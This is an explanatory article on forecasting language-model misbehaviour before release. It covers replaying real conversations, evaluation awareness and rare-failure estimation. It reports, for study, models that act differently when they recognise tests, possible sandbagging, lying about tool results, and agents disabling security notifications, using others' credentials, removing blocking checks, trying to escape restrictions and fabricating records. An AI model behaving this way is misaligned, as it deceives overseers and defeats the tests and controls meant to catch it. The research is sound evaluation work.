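- Fixed sets of questions covered mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, and the results generally looked good.
- Safety tests looked mainly for harm that a malicious user could do directly. They also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
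- In-house experts talked to the model at length. Some said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the update, and they seemed to like it.

None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the experts' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

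The users in the A/B test were ordinary ChatGPT users, so distribution shift probably does not explain the failure. The test measured approval, which flattery tends to raise. A larger test would have reduced the margin of error on approval without revealing the problem. Training had a similar weakness, because the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

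Problems became clear within two days of the full release. By then the GPT‑4o update was the default in a product with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy, which should help if the same failure returns. To find failures nobody has listed, a developer needs to see what a new model does in ordinary conversations before release.

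### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a way to do this at OpenAI:

1. Take a real conversation with the current model, pick one of the user's messages at random, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Use an automated auditor to search the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and language models with fixed instructions (graders) to count the known kinds.
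4. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The method assumes that people will send the new model roughly the same kinds of messages they sent the old one. If they do, each failure requires only a grader that can recognise it, not a special test.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They replayed messages from some conversations and used others to see what happened after release. All the conversations came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and identifying details were removed. The sample excluded business accounts, programming tools and conversations with attached files, so the results provide little evidence about those uses.

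The graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about what a tool had returned. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues filed forecasts on March 6, 2026, before release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use this second set, which the team could not have fitted to the outcomes. The studies of earlier releases were retrospective.

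### How good the forecasts were

A developer deciding whether to release a model first wants to know which problems will get worse. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a fixed collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For misbehaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts.

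Those percentages stand for 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concerned extremist content. No model failed on the prompts for that category, so the predicted change was zero. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the real rate of such content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 answers. A fixed set of hard prompts can miss such a change because it covers only situations in which older models failed. With small changes included, predictions from the simulation were correct in 20 of 27 cases and those from the challenging prompts in 16.

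The simulation also forecast the rates themselves. Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 10 counts as much as a rise from 10 to 100. Some misbehaviours are always far more common than others, so a forecast can get a high correlation just by reproducing that pattern. On the published rates for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of 0.88, and repeating GPT-5.2's rates gives 0.87.

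Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of cases. On average, the simulation did no better than repeating the last model's rates, though it did better on 11 of the 20 misbehaviours. It did better on 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. The table shows some of the simulation's largest successes and failures for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

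| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best at forecasting lying about tools, where the rate tripled and the simulation predicted nearly all of the increase. Emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, is one of the listed problems closest to what went wrong with GPT-4o. Its rate more than doubled, but the simulation did not predict an increase.

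The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues say errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

The simulation's advantage over challenging prompts is also uncertain. The simulation's estimates were better for 6 of the 9 misbehaviours that both methods covered, a difference that just reached statistical significance. But Williams and colleagues found and corrected a mistake in the challenging-prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the result as confirmatory. The forecasts filed before release did not significantly beat either alternative.

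Even a perfect match would show only that the graders found the same rate before and after release. If a grader misses half of all lies about tools in both sets of conversations, its forecast can look accurate but be half the true rate. To detect deception, the graders rely on the model's written reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

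### Changed conversations or an unfaithful environment

A forecast from replayed conversations can be wrong because users behave differently after the release, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model runs. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If the simulation reproduced those conditions, the rate in the replay would match the real rate, apart from chance.

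Suppose, with invented figures, that GPT-5.4 misbehaves in 30 of every 100,000 answers in deployment. Replaying its own conversations gives a rate of 10, and replaying GPT-5.2's conversations, as in the real forecast, gives 15. The replay environment therefore makes the estimate too low by a factor of 3, since the same model on the same conversations should have given 30. Using the older conversations raises the estimate by a factor of 1.5, which partly offsets that error and leaves the forecast too low by a factor of 2.

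In the real data, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfectly faithful environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software, since fixed, that generated answers differently from the live product. If they are right, the worst failure was largely an engineering fault and the forecasts should improve, but they have not yet shown this on a new release.

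The small effect of changed conversations is encouraging, but it applies only to a few months of the same product. Rates often varied more from week to week within a single release than from one release to the next, though OpenAI was also changing the model's standing instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence of robustness when a model gains substantially new abilities or tools.

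WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, provided a test of a much larger shift, because people were then using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Replaying 100,000 of these conversations with each newer model gave estimated rates of misbehaviour that were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons, the estimates from the old conversations correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, where guessing would give 50%. An outside researcher can therefore make a rough forecast without OpenAI's records.

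### Simulating tools and customers

Replay is harder when a model acts as an agent, because its next step depends on what its tools return. Letting an untested model delete files or send messages on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. This second model had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

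As a test of realism, GPT-5.4 was shown pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked to pick the real one. Without the extra information, the simulated session was mistaken for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing. But a more capable model may notice flaws that GPT-5.4 missed, and the model under test may well be more capable than GPT-5.4.

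The bank Nubank also simulated the customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compares real and simulated conversations for four versions of an assistant that handles card deliveries. The versions' scores in simulation correlated highly with their scores in production, though four versions are very few. Alcobaça and colleagues use the simulator only to choose which changes to test live, which doesn't require exact rates. After screening 29 set-ups in over 16,000 simulated conversations, they tried the chosen model on real customers. The share of sessions resolved without a request for human help rose by 8.82 percentage points. This supports using simulation to find promising candidates, but Nubank still needed the live trial to measure the size of the benefit.

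### Safety tests compared with real use

Most safety tests place a model in an invented situation designed to elicit unsafe behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares one such test with real use, taking cases from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The test measures whether an agent follows warnings it encounters during a long task.

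All six models behaved worse in the test than in real cases, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. Recognition of being tested is called evaluation awareness.

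The model's guess about the test's purpose mattered more than its awareness of being tested. When it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 46.1% overall. When it thought the test was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time. The difference makes sense because a model that mistakes a genuine warning for an attacker's trick has a reason to ignore it.

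We can't tell from those percentages alone whether the guesses caused the behaviour, since confusing cases might produce both a wrong guess and a bad decision. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the models. Telling them the correct purpose raised their success rate substantially, and telling them the wrong one lowered it. Telling them only that they were in a test made no significant difference, although most had probably inferred that already.

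This is good evidence that a mistaken guess can lower a test score, but it doesn't show that such guesses explain the whole gap. Infobae reports that Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases to real ones only approximately. If the test's warnings were more ambiguous than those in real projects, models would have done worse in the test even without recognising that it was a test. Six models are also too few to establish how the gap depends on awareness.

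The test was still useful for comparing models. OpenAI notes that models that scored better on it also tended to do better in production, much as image classifiers kept their ranking on the rebuilt ImageNet test. A developer could use such a test to choose between two models even if it gave a poor estimate of how often either one ignores warnings.

### When a model can tell a test from real use

If a model can tell test inputs from real ones, the two come from different distributions, and the guarantee for a fresh test set no longer applies. As in the XOR example, two rules can then fit every test. A model that always respects warnings gets the same score as one that respects them only when an input looks like a test.

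Williams and colleagues measured how easily a model can distinguish tests from real conversations by giving GPT-5.2 whole conversations and asking whether each was a test. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the conversations in every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real ones. It relied largely on obvious cues in the requests, such as exam-style questions.

Suppose the requests alone allow the same separation. Then at least 94.6% of real inputs look real, compared with at most 1.1% of test inputs, so real-looking inputs are at least 86 times as common in deployment as in the tests. If the model fails on at most 0.03% of test inputs, the lowest limit that the density-ratio rule can guarantee for its failure rate in deployment is about 2.6%. This worst case applies only if the model fails mainly on inputs that look real.

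A model that can recognise a test may not think about this while working, or change its behaviour because of it, so researchers also look for signs in the model's reasoning. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. Williams and colleagues found it in 62% to 76% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, and in 0.12% of real conversations. In replayed conversations, all three of their measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real conversations.

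Replay therefore removes most of the cues, at least in chat, but it may work less well for agents. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal that a session is artificial even when the task came from real use, and that a test which seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Older models were already fairly good at telling tests from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study of 1,000 transcripts in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models also tended to suspect tests too often, which would lead some of them to treat real use as a test.

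Anthropic reported in its 2026 Risk Report that its models recognised some evaluations and changed their behaviour, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company acknowledged that models may do so more consistently than researchers believe, which would make behavioural tests weaker evidence of good intentions. It also raised the possibility that models sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. A model might do this because someone told it to, or to reduce monitoring or improve its chances of release.

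Anthropic now builds some tests from real internal transcripts to make them more realistic, but acknowledges that its measures of models' awareness of being tested are imperfect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, examines the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools to read the model's internal states, and had another model judge whether awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice. It judged that this had happened in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

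The criticism is that Anthropic did not report which way those choices went or how much they changed. This matters because if awareness made the model more cautious, the tests understate how often it misbehaves in use, whereas in the OpenAI study the tests overstated it. A developer could estimate the effect by removing cues from a test, or by changing what the model believes about its purpose, and measuring the change in behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen did this through the prompt, and other researchers did it by fine-tuning copies of o3 on opposite facts about the grader.

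### Looking for rare failures

In December 2026, OpenAI described three ways it measures whether its models behave as intended. These methods differ most in what they can reveal about rare failures.

Fixed tests cover failures that the company already knows about. The tests for GPT-6.2, for example, check whether an agent gets round an explicit refusal of permission or obeys unauthorised requests from other agents. Developers can use such a test to repeat a rare situation as often as they like and see whether a new model handles it better. The result doesn't show how often the situation arises in use, and the test doesn't measure failures that nobody thought to include.

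Observing models during training and real use can reveal unexpected problems. In one case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to include security notifications and disabled them. But rare failures may take a long time to appear, and automated monitors can miss them. When a safeguard blocks an action, observers also can't see what the model would have done next. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own researchers, whose work differs from that of most users.

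For GPT-5.4, the simulation's auditors found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations. If the auditor were perfect, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.0004% on the rate of any particular unseen failure. Williams and colleagues assumed only that their auditor would notice a behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds, so their upper bound was about 0.003%. If 500 million people each received one answer, a failure just below that rate would occur about 14,000 times.

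Rarer failures will usually not appear in a simulation. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI therefore describes the method as representative only of risks that occur above a certain rate in current traffic.

Adversarial auditing, the third of OpenAI's methods, actively searches for failures. Other AI agents, given a large computing budget, invent situations, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to leave a restricted environment to recover lost data, and making up replacement records without telling the user. Such a search can prove that a failure is possible but can't show how common it is. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* also reports this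 limitation, based on OpenAI's account. If an auditor succeeds on its five-thousandth attempt, that does not mean the real rate is one in 5,000, because the auditor was deliberately steering towards failure. The real rate could be one in a thousand or one in a billion.

Williams and colleagues suggest combining a targeted search with ordinary sampling. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, but only when someone asks an agent to delete files, which happens in one conversation in 1,000. Among those conversations, the failure rate is one in 10,000, so a sample of 100,000 of them would contain about ten failures. Multiplying the measured rate by the group's share of all conversations gives the overall rate. This works only if the developer knows which group to examine and how common it is.

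### Extrapolating from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimated, for each prompt, the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful behaviour. These probabilities show how close the model came to failing, which a test that records only whether each answer was safe does not. When the behaviour is a specific text, its probability is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the successive tokens, so a researcher can measure a probability of one in a billion without generating a billion answers.

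Jones and colleagues then looked at the most dangerous prompt in samples of different sizes. A larger sample will usually contain a worse prompt, and they found that the highest probability grows predictably. If p is that probability, then in their model −log p shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that p is one in a billion for 100 prompts, and that −log p shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase.

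| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ p for the worst prompt | Chance that it produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 2.7 | About 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.8 | About 1 in 60 |

A tester who generated one answer to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no failures, and could conclude only that the average failure rate is probably below 0.3%. The measured probabilities also show that the risk rises quickly as the number of prompts grows, and that a million prompts should include one that causes a failure about once in 60 tries. The developer can then strengthen the safeguards before anyone sends such a prompt.

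Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking power-seeking actions. The forecasts could predict when a behaviour would emerge at up to 1,000 times the number of queries used to make them. At that ratio, a test of a few thousand prompts could support forecasts for a few million queries. This approaches the scale of a large release, though a popular chatbot receives far more.

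Small errors grow over that distance. Suppose that, in the invented example, the worst of the first 100 prompts had a probability of one in 100 million instead of one in a billion, while the worst of 1,000 prompts stayed at one in a million. Then −log p would shrink by only a quarter with each tenfold increase in prompts, and the forecast for a million prompts would be about one in 340 instead of one in 60.

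The extrapolation also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the first ones. People trying to misuse a model will send worse prompts than a random sample contains, and a new tool can allow failures that no earlier prompt could have caused. For instance, if a chatbot gains the ability to make payments, its old conversations can't be used to estimate how often it will pay the wrong person, because they contain no near misses.
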